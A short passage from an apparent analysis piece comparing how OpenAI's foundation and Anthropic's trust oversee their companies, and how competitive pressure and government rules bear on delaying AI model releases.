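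On paper, OpenAI's foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. But the foundation's grants depend on OpenAI's share price, and most of its directors also run the company. Anthropic's trustees don't have these conflicts of interest, but their power is narrower and the founders can help take it away. OpenAI could strengthen its arrangement by filling more of the foundation's board with people who have no role in the company, and Anthropic could strengthen its own by giving the trust a right to delay a release.

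Anthropic's record so far covers only periods when the trust and the founders agreed. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that this agreement helped the company hold back its Mythos model in 2026, but that the company believed it was ahead of its competitors at the time. In November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would not bend to business pressure. The six-week training delay followed later that month. The trust will face a harder test if the founders want to release a model to catch up with a rival and the trustees want to wait.

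Even if the trust wins such a dispute, Anthropic can control only its own models. Fried and Reiter point out that companies without guardians will take the business that a more cautious company gives up. A delay could still reduce the danger if it prevented an accident or persuaded others to wait. But governments would have to set rules for all the companies to hold back competitors that refuse to wait.
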